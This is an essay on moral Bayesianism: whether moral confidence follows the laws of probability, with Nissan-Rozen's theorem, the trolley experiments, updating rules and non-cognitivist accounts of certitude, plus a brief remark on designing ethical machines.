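# Whether human moral judgement can be modelled as probabilistic reasoning, and what follows for machine ethics

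## What it would mean for moral judgement to be probabilistic

A moral claim states that something is right, wrong, permissible, or morally better than something else. People accept such claims with more or less confidence. Someone may be sure that torture is wrong, fairly sure that eating meat is, and unsure about breaking a promise to a friend who has since died. People also judge one another without knowing all the facts. Both kinds of doubt resemble doubt about tomorrow's weather, which probability theory can model, so philosophers and psychologists have asked whether the theory fits moral judgement too. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) traces part of this question, how to act when unsure what morality requires, to Catholic writers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* (Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril) uses the term "moral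 Bayesianism" for the modern thesis that people's degrees of confidence in their moral judgements have the structure of probabilities.

A probability is always a probability of something, though, and in moral cases it is easy to lose track of what.

### One theft, four probabilities

Suppose a shopper sees a man slip a loaf and a tin of baby formula under his coat and walk out of the supermarket.

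Someone judging a theft might wonder what it will cause, such as whether a child will eat tonight or whether the shop will dock a cashier's pay. The probability she assigns to each result is an outcome probability. Moral judgement responds to results. Guzmán, Barbato, Sznycer and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, describe a forager who could steal fish from a neighbour for his sick brother. He may feel that he should take all of it if it would save his brother's life, but none if it would only help him recover from a cold a day sooner. A real forager would rarely know which case he was in, so he would have to judge how likely the fish was to help.

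She might also be unsure why the man did it. *How Likely Is it that I Would Act the Same Way* (2024) opens with almost the same case: stealing is wrong, but learning that a thief is feeding his family can turn blame into praise. Here the probability concerns a fact about the man, which enough investigation could establish.

Even if the detective reports that the man has no money, his daughter is hungry, the food bank was shut, and the supermarket chain will never notice the loss, the shopper may still be unsure whether the man did wrong. This is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct even when the facts are known. It can be expressed as a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in a moral claim. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect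 eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she may eat out.

A pollster outside the shop could ignore all of this and try only to predict what the next bystander will say. If 70 of the last 100 bystanders called the theft wrong, a simple model gives the next one a 0.7 chance of doing so. This is a choice probability, a statistical model's estimate of how likely a person is to give a certain answer. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (2025) used regression models to relate pupils' verdicts on "indirect stealing", such as not returning money, to their backgrounds, and found that urban pupils were more likely than rural ones to call it wrong. A choice probability of 0.7 doesn't measure how unsure anyone is, because all 100 bystanders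 could have been completely certain, 70 that the theft was wrong and 30 that it wasn't.

Ordinary people seem to distinguish doubt about facts from doubt about values. In *Uncertain Facts or Uncertain Values*, Theisen and Germar (2024) asked 265 people to describe a moral question they were unsure about and to rate different aspects of their uncertainty. The ratings fell into three clusters: lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about the moral evaluation itself. In a second study, they had 402 people each rate eight scenarios, varying how certain the consequences were and whether values conflicted. Uncertain consequences mainly raised the factual kinds of doubt, and value conflict mainly raised the moral kind, though the two are related and the effects overlapped somewhat. These findings leave open whether the doubts have the structure of probabilities.

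### The laws

Andrei Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1933) gave the standard axioms. To apply them, suppose the shopper thinks the man has exactly one of three motives: need (probability 0.2), resale (0.5) or the thrill of it (0.3).

- **Non-negativity.** No probability is below zero: P(A) ≥ 0. Her three numbers pass.
- **Normalisation.** The whole set of possibilities, written Ω, has probability 1: P(Ω) = 1. She is certain that one of the three motives is the true one, and 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.
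- **Finite additivity.** If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Her probability that he stole for resale or for the thrill has to be 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* treats non-negativity and normalisation as largely conventions that fix the scale. Additivity is the more substantive axiom, which Cohen and his co-authors illustrate by comparing believing with wanting. If you know that your hot drink will be either coffee or tea, and you believe to degree 0.6 that it will be tea, you must believe to degree 0.4 that it will be coffee. But you can want tea to degree 0.9 and coffee to degree 0.5 without being irrational. Your desire for "coffee or tea" should then be a weighted average of the two, say 0.7 if you think them equally likely, not their sum, 1.4. Psychologists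 can therefore test whether moral confidence adds up in the way belief does.

If a shopper has credence 0.6 that the man did wrong in committing the theft, additivity requires her to have credence 0.4 that he did not. That 0.4 covers both the possibility that the theft was admirable and the possibility that it was neither wrong nor admirable. She can give the first a credence of 0.1 and the second 0.3 and still obey the axiom.

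Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, concerns learning. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, and write P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The shopper began with a probability of 0.2 that the man was in need. She now recalls that he walked past the whisky and took formula. If a man in need would do this with probability 0.8, and a man with another motive with probability 0.2, the overall probability of what she saw is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that he was in need therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. The equation follows from the axioms and the usual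 definition of conditional probability, but a further principle about how to learn is needed to conclude that she should adopt 0.5 as her new credence once she has the evidence.

Her verdict on the theft ought to move as well, and additivity determines how far. Suppose she has credence 0.3 that the theft was wrong if he was in need, and 0.95 that it was wrong if he wasn't. Before she recalled the whisky, her overall credence that he did wrong was 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.82. Afterwards it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.625. She has become a good deal less sure that he did wrong, though her moral views have not changed. The whole shift comes from her increased credence that he was in need. Even if she knew his motive for certain, she would still have a credence of 0.3 or 0.95 that the theft was wrong. An experimenter who recorded only the drop from 0.82 to 0.625 could not tell whether it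 came from doubt about the facts or doubt about morality, so it is important to specify what each probability is a probability of.

Expected value brings in what is at stake. Multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Suppose a man's theft has a 0.7 chance of feeding his family, which we value at +10, and a 0.3 chance of ending in an arrest that leaves them worse off, which we value at −20. The theft's expected value is 7 − 6 = +1, slightly better than going home with nothing, which we value at 0. If the chance of success falls to 0.6, the expected value becomes 6 − 8 = −2. This calculation takes the values +10 and −20 as given, but ethical arguments are usually about how to assign such values. We can also apply the calculation to moral theories, using our credence in each theory as the probability and that theory's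 valuation of the act as the value. The result is the act's expected choiceworthiness, which some philosophers propose as a guide for people who cannot decide between theories.

### How sure, and how wrong

Expected value calculations treat probability and value as separate quantities, but everyday moral talk often doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who says "That was very wrong" may mean that they are very confident the act was wrong, that the offence was grave, or both.

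In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2009, first published in 2002), the philosopher Michael Smith distinguished certitude, which is how sure a person is of a moral judgement, from importance, which is how wrong or right she takes the act to be. As Cohen and his co-authors point out, many people are just as confident that lying to a friend for selfish reasons is wrong as they are that killing the innocent is wrong, but still think the killing far worse. Their certitude might be 0.99 for both, while importance is 5 for the lie and 5,000 for the killing. A person can also be less sure of the judgement to which she attaches more importance. MacAskill and his co-authors describe someone who has little confidence that an autonomous life is of great value in itself, and a lot of confidence that bodily pleasure is of moderate value.

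Only certitude could obey the probability axioms. Importance has no natural maximum of 1, and it need not sum to 1 across alternatives. For example, a father may think it gravely wrong to steal and gravely wrong to let his daughter go hungry, though he must do one or the other.

Smith also distinguished robustness, which Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, describes as the stability of a person's confidence when she gets new information. Robustness differs from certitude, since a person who holds strong opinions but changes them depending on which newspaper she read that morning has plenty of certitude and very little robustness.

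Certitude and importance often occur together. *Truth, control, and value motivations* discusses an experiment in which participants rated murder as more obviously unacceptable than falsely telling a friend that she does not look fat in a pair of jeans. The less obvious a case was, the more often participants went along with a unanimous majority, as one would expect if the obviousness ratings reflected real doubt. Because of this overlap, a researcher who asks "how wrong was this?" on a scale from 0 to 100 may be measuring certitude in some people and importance in others, and cannot tell which from the answers alone.

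Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state certitude is. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, while non-cognitivists hold that they are attitudes more like desires. For a cognitivist, certitude is credence in a moral claim. Smith thought that non-cognitivists had no good account of certitude, and they have offered several in reply. Moral Bayesianism in its bare form is compatible with both views, because a state could have the structure of probability without being a belief.

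### Do people, should people, should machines

Experiments bear directly on the descriptive question of whether people's moral judgements follow the laws of probability, but whether they should is a normative question. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the normative debate with two examples. A truck driver who cannot tell whether there are people in front of him acts wrongly, given what he knows, if he drives on, even if the road turns out to be clear. A diner knows everything about how the cow lived and died but is unsure whether animals have the kind of moral status that would make it wrong to eat them. The debate is about whether her doubt counts against ordering the steak in the way the driver's doubt counts against driving on. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, calls the view that we should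 treat the two kinds of doubt more or less alike "moral uncertaintism". A survey of diners could not refute that view, because the way people actually reason may be mistaken.

Engineers designing a machine to make ethical decisions must choose whether it should use probabilities, and if so which ones. They can fit a statistical model to human verdicts, which gives choice probabilities. Such a model can predict what people will say about the theft without containing any credence about whether the theft was wrong. Or they can give the machine credences in rival moral theories and have it compute expected choiceworthiness, whether or not people think that way. Descriptive findings affect the two designs differently. If people's confidence turned out to violate the additivity axiom, a machine meant to predict their reactions would have to reproduce the error, while one meant to decide consistently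 would have to avoid it.

### The trolley cases

Much of the experimental work uses two stories that philosophers invented for another purpose. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the versions that psychologists borrowed. In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but the bystander is on a bridge above the track, next to a very large man. If she pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley, which will kill him but save the five.

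In both stories one person dies if five are saved, yet most people accept pulling the switch and reject the push. Shou and Song, in *Moral reasoning as probability reasoning*, describe earlier results of this kind by how likely subjects are to choose a "consequentialist" judgement, based on results, or a "deontological" one, which gives weight to duties and prohibitions. That likelihood is a choice probability. The stories also contain outcome probabilities, which their writers meant to fix at 1 by saying that the five *will* live.

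Shou, Olney, Smithson and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, found that participants mostly gave the outcomes a probability below 100%, even though the wording presented them as certain. Participants were also surer that the five would survive in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm happens at a distance as it does with the switch, than in "personal" ones such as the footbridge. Doubt about whether a falling body can stop a trolley might therefore explain part of the difference between the two verdicts. If the man is sure to die once pushed, and the five are sure to die otherwise, pushing kills one person and saves 5p lives on average, where p is the chance that it works. Pushing therefore leads to more expected deaths than not pushing only when p is below 0.2. Anyone who thinks the push has a better chance than that, and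 still refuses, must be giving weight to something other than the expected number of deaths.

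## The view that moral judgements are degrees of belief

In *Reasoning with Comparative Moral Judgements* (2017), the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen admits to accepting three claims about the trolley cases that he also thinks cannot all be true:

- S: It is permissible to pull the switch.
- F: It is impermissible to push the man off the bridge.
- N: There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

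Each claim still seems right to him after he has read the papers, sat through the lectures and discussed the cases for many hours. But if the cases do not differ morally, it can't be permissible to kill one person to save five in the first and impermissible in the second. He reports that about 70 per cent of people accept both S and F, and he suspects that many would also accept N, though he knows of no study that has tested this.

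His explanation is a strong version of moral Bayesianism. Moral judgements are beliefs, the beliefs come in degrees, and the degrees ought to obey the laws of probability. On this view a perfectly rational person can accept three clashing claims, by dividing her credence like this:

| Credence | S | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | true | true | false |
| 1/3 | true | false | true |
| 1/3 | false | true | true |

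Each claim is true in two of the three rows, so each has credence 2/3. All three are never true in the same row, so the combination has credence 0, as it should if the claims are inconsistent. Someone with these credences can say yes when asked about any one claim and no when asked about all three together. If a psychologist objected, Nissan-Rozen thinks this person could fairly reply that the psychologist had asked for a yes or a no, and that they gave whichever answer was more probable.

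Henry Kyburg described the same pattern in 1961, in the lottery paradox. If a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, it is rational to be 99.9 per cent sure of each ticket that it will lose, and completely sure that they will not all lose. In the trolley case, strong moral intuitions, rather than odds, support each claim. At least one of the intuitions is misleading, but Nissan-Rozen doesn't know which. He finds the same structure in Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think that they must save a drowning child in front of them even if it ruins their shoes, that they may decline to spend the price of the shoes on saving children far away, and that the two cases do not differ morally.

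A referee pointed out that each pair of claims in the table has a credence of only 1/3, yet people seem happy to affirm S and F together. Nissan-Rozen isn't sure that he shares this intuition, but for those who do, he offers a second distribution, with 9/24 on all three claims and 5/24 on each way of accepting exactly two. Every pair then gets 14/24, but the combination of all three, which is supposed to be impossible, gets 3/8. Someone who is certain that the three claims clash cannot give "S and F" more than 1/2 without giving N less than 1/2. So the lottery pattern fits a person who answers one question at a time, but it is a much poorer fit for someone who affirms both verdicts together and still denies that there is any difference.

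A cognitivist could also deny that moral judgements come in degrees and say that they are beliefs a person either has or lacks. Nissan-Rozen has often met this all-or-nothing view in conversation, though he knows of no published argument for it. Cohen and colleagues mention a compromise, on which a moral judgement is sometimes all-or-nothing and sometimes graded. An all-or-nothing cognitivist can say that anyone who accepts S, F and N has made a mistake and should give one of them up, or she can agree with Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, who argued in 2015 that a rational person's full beliefs need not all be consistent. Nissan-Rozen grants that the trolley claims don't refute her, and his main argument against her view concerns how she would change her mind.

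### Better, worse and round again

The argument is about comparative judgements, which rank one act as morally better than another. Suppose the shopper who saw the theft can pay for the goods herself (A), say nothing (B) or call the guard (C). She gives credence 1/3 to each of three rankings, listed from best to worst: A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A.

Paying beats silence in A-B-C and C-A-B, so she is 2/3 confident that A is better than B. Silence beats the guard in A-B-C and B-C-A, so she is 2/3 confident that B is better than C. And the guard beats paying in C-A-B and B-C-A, so she is 2/3 confident that C is better than A. Each step of the circle is likely, though she has no credence at all in a moral order that runs in a circle. (Condorcet's voting paradox has the same form, with three voters in place of the three thirds.)

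If she always acted on the more probable comparison, she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nissan-Rozen asks how she ought to think in this position, which is a separate question from how to act on moral credences, a problem with a large literature. She knows that at least one of her three likely claims is false, so if nothing forces her to choose now, she should look for more arguments, consult people she trusts, and reconsider what she has already heard. An all-or-nothing believer who notices that his judgements form a circle should do the same, but Nissan-Rozen's theorem is meant to show that he has no acceptable way to do it.

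### The theorem

Take someone who ranks three acts and then becomes convinced, by an argument or a book or a friend, of a verdict about two of them. He needs a rule that takes his present ranking and the new verdict and gives him his next ranking. Nissan-Rozen sets three conditions:

- Stability: if the new verdict agrees with his ranking, the ranking stays as it is.
- Respectfulness: his new ranking agrees with the new verdict.
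- Commutativity: if two verdicts are consistent with each other, he ends with the same ranking whichever he receives first.

No rule meets all three conditions. Suppose a person ranks A over B over C, then becomes convinced that C is better than A. His next ranking is X.

1. By respectfulness, X puts C above A.
2. Now suppose that he also hears an argument that A is better than B. If he hears it before the argument about C, it changes nothing, by stability, and the argument about C then takes him to X. If he hears it afterwards, when he already holds X, he must end with A above B, by respectfulness. By commutativity the two routes end in the same ranking, so X itself puts A above B. The only ranking with C above A and A above B is C-A-B.
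3. Suppose instead that the extra argument is that B is better than C. The same reasoning shows that X puts B above C, and the only ranking with B above C and C above A is B-C-A.
4. X cannot be both C-A-B and B-C-A, so there is no such rule.

"C is better than A" conflicts with "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" taken together. Someone who holds all three judgements has to give up at least one, and his ranking gives him no basis for choosing which.

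Graded belief avoids this, since a believer in degrees can leave the question open. Suppose she starts with 0.6 on A-B-C, 0.15 on C-A-B, 0.15 on B-C-A and 0.1 on C-B-A. If we take the more probable side of each comparison, she ranks A over B over C. If she becomes certain that C is better than A, she discards A-B-C and rescales the rest to 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. She now gives 0.375 to both "A is better than B" and "B is better than C", and she need not favour either. If she then becomes certain that A is better than B, only C-A-B survives. If she instead starts by becoming certain that A is better than B, which she had believed to degree 0.75, she keeps only A-B-C and C-A-B. Becoming certain that C is better than A then rules out A-B-C, and she again ends at C-A-B. An argument for something she already thought likely has still changed her beliefs, which stability forbids for the all-or-nothing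 believer.

### Must an all-or-nothing believer ignore order?

One way to escape the theorem is to drop commutativity and let the order in which we hear arguments affect our moral judgements. Nissan-Rozen thinks almost nobody will want to do this, because order would be relevant in itself only on an odd view of morality, such as one on which God sends messages through the sequence of arguments. Experiments can settle whether people's verdicts do depend on order, but he is asking whether they should.

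The all-or-nothing believer might answer that the order of his experiences ought not to matter, but the order of their effects on him may. Nissan-Rozen replies that this helps him very little. Suppose one argument always leaves him judging A better than B, whatever he thought before, and another always leaves him judging C better than A. Then swapping the arguments swaps the effects, and the old problem returns. To avoid it, he must say that for at least one pair among any three acts, either nothing could change his mind or only a strange kind of experience could, one that can overturn his judgement whichever way it goes. News that he has been reasoning badly may work like that, but an ordinary argument for one side doesn't.

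A better way for him to escape the proof is to remember what he has heard. The proof treats a person's present ranking as his whole state of mind, so an argument for something he already believes has no effect on him. Suppose he instead remembers every verdict he has heard a convincing argument for, and has a fixed list of fallback rankings: A-B-C, then C-A-B, then B-C-A, then the other three. He always holds the highest ranking on the list that fits all those verdicts. The case for "C is better than A" moves him to C-A-B. If he also hears the case for "B is better than C", whether before or after, he ends at B-C-A. As long as the verdicts he hears are consistent with one another, he satisfies the spirit of all three conditions without having a numerical degree of belief in anything.

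Nissan-Rozen could say that the fallback list expresses confidence, because putting C-A-B above B-C-A amounts to finding it more plausible. He is inclined to count anyone who adds a non-probabilistic measure of confidence to moral judgements as an unorthodox sort of Bayesian. If a non-cognitivist adds a probabilistic one, he regards the remaining disagreement as merely verbal. But ranking claims by plausibility requires much less than assigning them probabilities. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, places comparative confidence, the judgement that one claim is at least as likely as another, between all-or-nothing belief and numerical credence. The theorem gives a cognitivist good reason to move from all-or-nothing belief to something like comparative confidence, but no reason to think that her confidence should add up as probabilities do.

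Christian List pointed out to Nissan-Rozen that the proof can also be generalised beyond morality, to other sets of three or more claims that cannot all be true. For example, it applies to someone with all-or-nothing beliefs about which of three mountains is highest. He too either needs degrees of belief or should keep a record of his reasons.

### Why the degrees should be probabilities

Nissan-Rozen assumes that moral credences should obey the laws of probability, because he sees no reason why the usual arguments for those laws should fail for moral beliefs. Vallinder examined those arguments and found that most of them carry over if cognitivism is true.

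One is the Dutch book argument. Suppose the shopper has credence 0.6 that the theft was wrong and also 0.6 that it was not. If her credences set her prices, she will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the theft was wrong, and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it wasn't. She will spend £1.20 and get back exactly £1. Nobody could settle such a bet, but Vallinder points out that the same is true of a bet on how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out. The argument depends on her regarding the two bets as fair even though together they must lose her money.

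Accuracy arguments lead to the same conclusion without involving money. Each credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, counting 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Her pair of 0.6s scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not the theft was wrong. A pair of 0.5s scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She could therefore have known, without settling any moral question, that 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth.

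Many philosophers think that a basic moral truth could not have been otherwise, which complicates the Dutch book argument. If utilitarianism is true in every possible world, then a bet against it loses in every possible world, and the argument would seem to imply that anyone with the slightest doubt about it is irrational. Vallinder borrows a solution from Anna Mahtani, on which a loss counts as sure only if it would occur however one interpreted the non-logical words in the claims. The two bets on the theft lose whatever "wrong" means, so they still count as a sure loss, but a bet against utilitarianism does not, because it would win under some interpretations.

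Vallinder is less convinced by arguments that derive probabilities from preferences. When applied to morality, these arguments require every pair of moral theories to share a scale of value, which he thinks is implausible. He also suspects that people are more often unable to say which of two claims is more likely when the claims are moral than when they are factual. If he is right, a set of probability functions may represent a reasonable person's moral opinions better than a single function.

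### Learning without certainty

Moral arguments seldom make anyone certain of anything. For changes of mind that stop short of certainty, Bayesians use a rule devised by Richard Jeffrey. Write p for the old credences and q for the new. If an experience changes the credence in a claim A, then for any other claim B,

q(B) = q(A) × p(B | A) + q(not-A) × p(B | not-A).

The credences in B given A and in B given not-A stay fixed, and only their weights change. The shopper's verdict on the theft changed in this way when she became surer that the man was in need.

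Jeffrey's rule can also depend on order, which is a problem for Nissan-Rozen. If one change sets the credence in a claim at 0.6 and another sets it at 0.4, the final credence is whichever was set last. With two different claims, the order makes no difference if the claims are probabilistically independent, but comparative judgements are hardly ever independent in the way he needs. Take the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than C". Every ranking that puts A above C makes at least one of them true, and A-B-C makes both true. So given that A is better than C, their probabilities add up to at least 1, and to more than 1 if A-B-C has any credence. No ranking that puts C above A makes both true, so given that C is better than A, their probabilities add up to at most 1. If both claims were independent of how A compares with C, the two sums would have to be equal, which is possible only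 if A-B-C has credence 0. But A-B-C is the same starting ranking that caused the problem for the all-or-nothing believer.

Nissan-Rozen admits that this looks like the same problem, and answers by distinguishing experiences from their effects. Suppose one experience raises a credence from 0.2 to 0.4 and another then raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. Swapping the two resulting credences gives a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 followed by a fall to 0.4. These can't be the same two experiences in reverse order, because one now lowers the credence. Marc Lange first made this defence, as Cassell (2019) recounts in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*.

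To swap the experiences themselves, we need a measure of each that doesn't depend on where the person started. In 1978 Hartry Field supplied one, now usually called the Bayes factor, which is the new odds on the claim divided by the old odds. Going from a credence of 0.2 to 0.4 raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 8/3. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 raises them from 2/3 to 3/2, a factor of 9/4. If the second experience comes first, it raises the odds from 1/4 to 9/16, a credence of 0.36, and the other experience then raises them to 3/2, which is 0.6 again. The result is the same because the starting odds are multiplied by the same two factors in either order.

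If moral judgements are degrees of belief, that affects how we should respond to other people's opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a voter who is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win and then reads an equally well-informed columnist who is 80 per cent confident. If the voter splits the difference at 60 per cent, and does the same with a second columnist's opinion about another race, her final opinions can depend on which columnist she read first. If she instead multiplies her odds by the columnist's, she arrives at about 73 per cent and the order no longer matters. They prove that, given some mild conditions on how the two opinions combine, only this method guarantees that order won't matter. They also describe cases where order should matter, such as when a pundit gives wild answers because you insulted him by interviewing his rival first.

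Nissan-Rozen's defence therefore works if each piece of moral evidence has a fixed Bayes factor. He thinks typical moral evidence does, and leaves readers to test this on their own examples. An obvious one to try is the strong intuition that it would be wrong to push the man.

### Intuitions as evidence

Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, gives an example of what can go wrong. You glance at a jellybean, it looks red, and your credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a Bayes factor of 81. Then you notice that the lights are tinted red, so your confidence should fall. Under Jeffrey's rule it can't, if you initially thought the colour of the lights had no bearing on the colour of the bean. Noticing the lights first doesn't help either, because if the order of the experiences is to make no difference, the glance must still have a Bayes factor of 81.

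In the moral case, the intuition about pushing takes the place of the glance. Nissan-Rozen lists several reasons to distrust moral intuitions. They may be emotionally loaded, left over from the environment in which we evolved, or produced by mental shortcuts that misfire in unusual cases. He uses these reasons to explain why a rational person might end up with three conflicting claims. But someone who accepts such an explanation should give the intuition less weight, which she cannot do if its Bayes factor is fixed. The fixed factor that rescues Jeffrey's rule therefore fits badly with Nissan-Rozen's account of why our moral evidence misleads us.

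One remedy is to treat "I have this intuition" as a fact learned for certain and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that pushing is wrong, and thinks she would have the intuition with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.3 if it isn't. Noticing the intuition raises her credence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If she later learns that the idea of shoving anyone would produce the same reaction with probability 0.9 whether or not it was wrong, her credence returns to 0.5. Weisberg objects that a person can also be wrong about her own experiences, so the same difficulty arises for beliefs about those experiences. That seems a smaller worry here, since people rarely doubt that they find the push repugnant. A more practical difficulty, which Pettigrew and Weisberg raise about opinions in general, is that we may never have formed the credences the calculation needs. In *How to Learn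 from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow proposes a new updating rule that lets background beliefs undercut what experience supports.

Under this remedy, an intuition is evidence for a moral claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. In the example, the intuition has some force because these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, but it would have none if both were 0.9. Someone who believes that evolution would have given us the same intuitions whatever the moral truth was should assign equal probabilities for every intuition, so no intuition will change her moral beliefs. Her probabilities and Nissan-Rozen's are both consistent with the laws of probability. He says that most people treat intuitions as an important kind of moral evidence, which is surely true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

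If a moral claim is true at all, it is true in every possible world, which makes it unclear what "if the moral claim is false" can mean. Vallinder represents a moral claim as the set of moral theories on which it is true, and a factual claim as a set of possible worlds. Credences then cover pairs of a world and a theory, so a person can ask how likely an intuition is on a given theory. His main example of moral evidence is testimony. When someone whom a person judges trustworthy and wise says that an act is wrong, she can learn for certain that he said it and raise her credence accordingly. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a more restrictive view, on which it is never reasonable to form a moral judgement because of someone's testimony but sometimes reasonable to revise one. A Bayesian would find that hard to accept as it stands, because she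 uses the same rule to form a judgement by raising a credence from 0.5 as she does to revise one by lowering a credence from 0.9.

Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule both assume that a person already has a credence in each relevant possibility, so they don't cover every way of learning about morality. A philosophy student who meets an argument or a theory for the first time has no credence in it to update. Vallinder calls this awareness growth, and argues that Bayesians must allow for it if they want to keep reflective equilibrium, the standard method in ethics of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The rational constraints on such changes are much weaker than those on ordinary updating. Thinking of an argument for the first time is also one of Nissan-Rozen's examples of what prompts moral reasoning, so his Bayesian, too, will sometimes have to change her mind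 without a rule that determines by how much.

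## The view that moral confidence is not a kind of belief

Nissan-Rozen's account depends on the claim that moral judgements are beliefs, which non-cognitivists deny. On their view, the shopper's verdict on the theft is more like a wish that people wouldn't steal. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, names the Humean theory of motivation as one of the ideas behind the view. On that theory, a person uses her beliefs only to work out how to get what she wants, and she won't act without a desire. Moral judgements do seem to move people to act, which is a reason to class them with desires.

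Early non-cognitivists didn't worry much about certitude. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, quotes A. J. Ayer, who wrote in 1936 that calling an action right or wrong makes no factual statement. Ayer would probably have been happy to add that such a judgement contains nothing to be certain of. Most of his successors want to keep the ordinary idea that people can be more or less sure of their moral views, and Smith's 2002 challenge is aimed at them.

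Take a man who is almost certain that dodging taxes is a minor wrong, and who half suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one. A cognitivist can describe him with two pairs of numbers, since each belief has a degree and each wrong has a size. A non-cognitivist seems to have only two disapprovals, each with a single strength. If strength stands for certitude, he disapproves more of the tax dodge, and nothing is left to represent how much worse the chicken might be. If strength stands for importance, nothing is left to represent his doubt. A desire can also be more or less stable over time, but that already corresponds to robustness. (The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström had made the same argument in a textbook of 1990, as MacAskill and colleagues note.)

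A non-cognitivist could keep the view and deny that moral judgements vary in certitude, but hardly anyone does, because people obviously have moral doubts. Non-cognitivists usually look instead for a second scale that could represent certitude.

One proposal is that the strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises represents importance, and the strength of her desire to *have* that desire represents certitude. MacAskill and colleagues object that a demon might threaten to harm Mary's family unless she wants to keep her promises, without caring whether she keeps them. Mary would then badly want to have the desire, but she would be no surer that promise-keeping is right. They also ask why the first desire shouldn't represent certitude and the second importance.

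### Adding a belief

Lenman and Ridge both tried to explain the second scale as the strength of an ordinary factual belief. In the simplest hybrid view, a utilitarian who judges a vegetarian diet right has a general desire for acts that maximise happiness and believes that the diet is such an act. The strength of the belief gives certitude and the strength of the desire gives importance. But this captures only her doubt about the diet's effects, and she might be sure of those and still wonder whether happiness is what matters.

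Lenman replaced happiness with the approval of a better informed and cleverer version of oneself. On his view, wondering whether lying is wrong means wondering whether that improved self would disapprove of it. MacAskill and colleagues object that this proposal has the same problem. The non-cognitivist has to describe the improved self in purely factual terms, and under any such description someone can be certain what that self would say but unsure whether it would be right.

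Ridge tried to close the gap in 2007 by making certitude depend on both how sure a person is that an ideal advisor would approve of the act and how strongly she wants to do what the advisor approves of, relative to her other desires. Importance depended on how strongly the advisor would want her to do it. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson found an awkward consequence. Suppose a woman's desire to follow her advisor has a strength of 6 and her other desires average 3, a ratio of 2. If she falls in love and the average rises to 4, the ratio drops to 1.5, and on Ridge's account she is now less sure that torture is wrong. Ridge had chosen relative strength because, if certitude depended on absolute strength, a bout of depression would have the same effect.

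Ridge has since given up the account. In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), he calls the implication about love "insane" and points out another: if he met the advisor and found him magnificent, he would at once become more confident of all his moral judgements. He also accepts an objection made to nearly every account of this type, which is that certitude runs from 0 to 1, while we can always imagine someone wanting a thing more than she does.

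### Being for blame

Andrew Sepielli took his second scale from a theory designed to solve a different problem, the Frege–Geach problem. Non-cognitivists have long struggled to say what moral words mean inside longer sentences. For example, if "the theft was wrong" expresses disapproval of the theft, they must also say what "the theft was not wrong" expresses. It can't merely express a lack of disapproval, since someone who has never considered the theft lacks it too. It could more plausibly express tolerance, but then the non-cognitivist has to explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of something and tolerate it.

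In 2008, Mark Schroeder proposed explaining moral judgements with a single attitude, which he calls "being for". To judge theft wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to judge it not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. These judgements conflict because blaming and not blaming are inconsistent, just as two beliefs conflict when the things believed are inconsistent.

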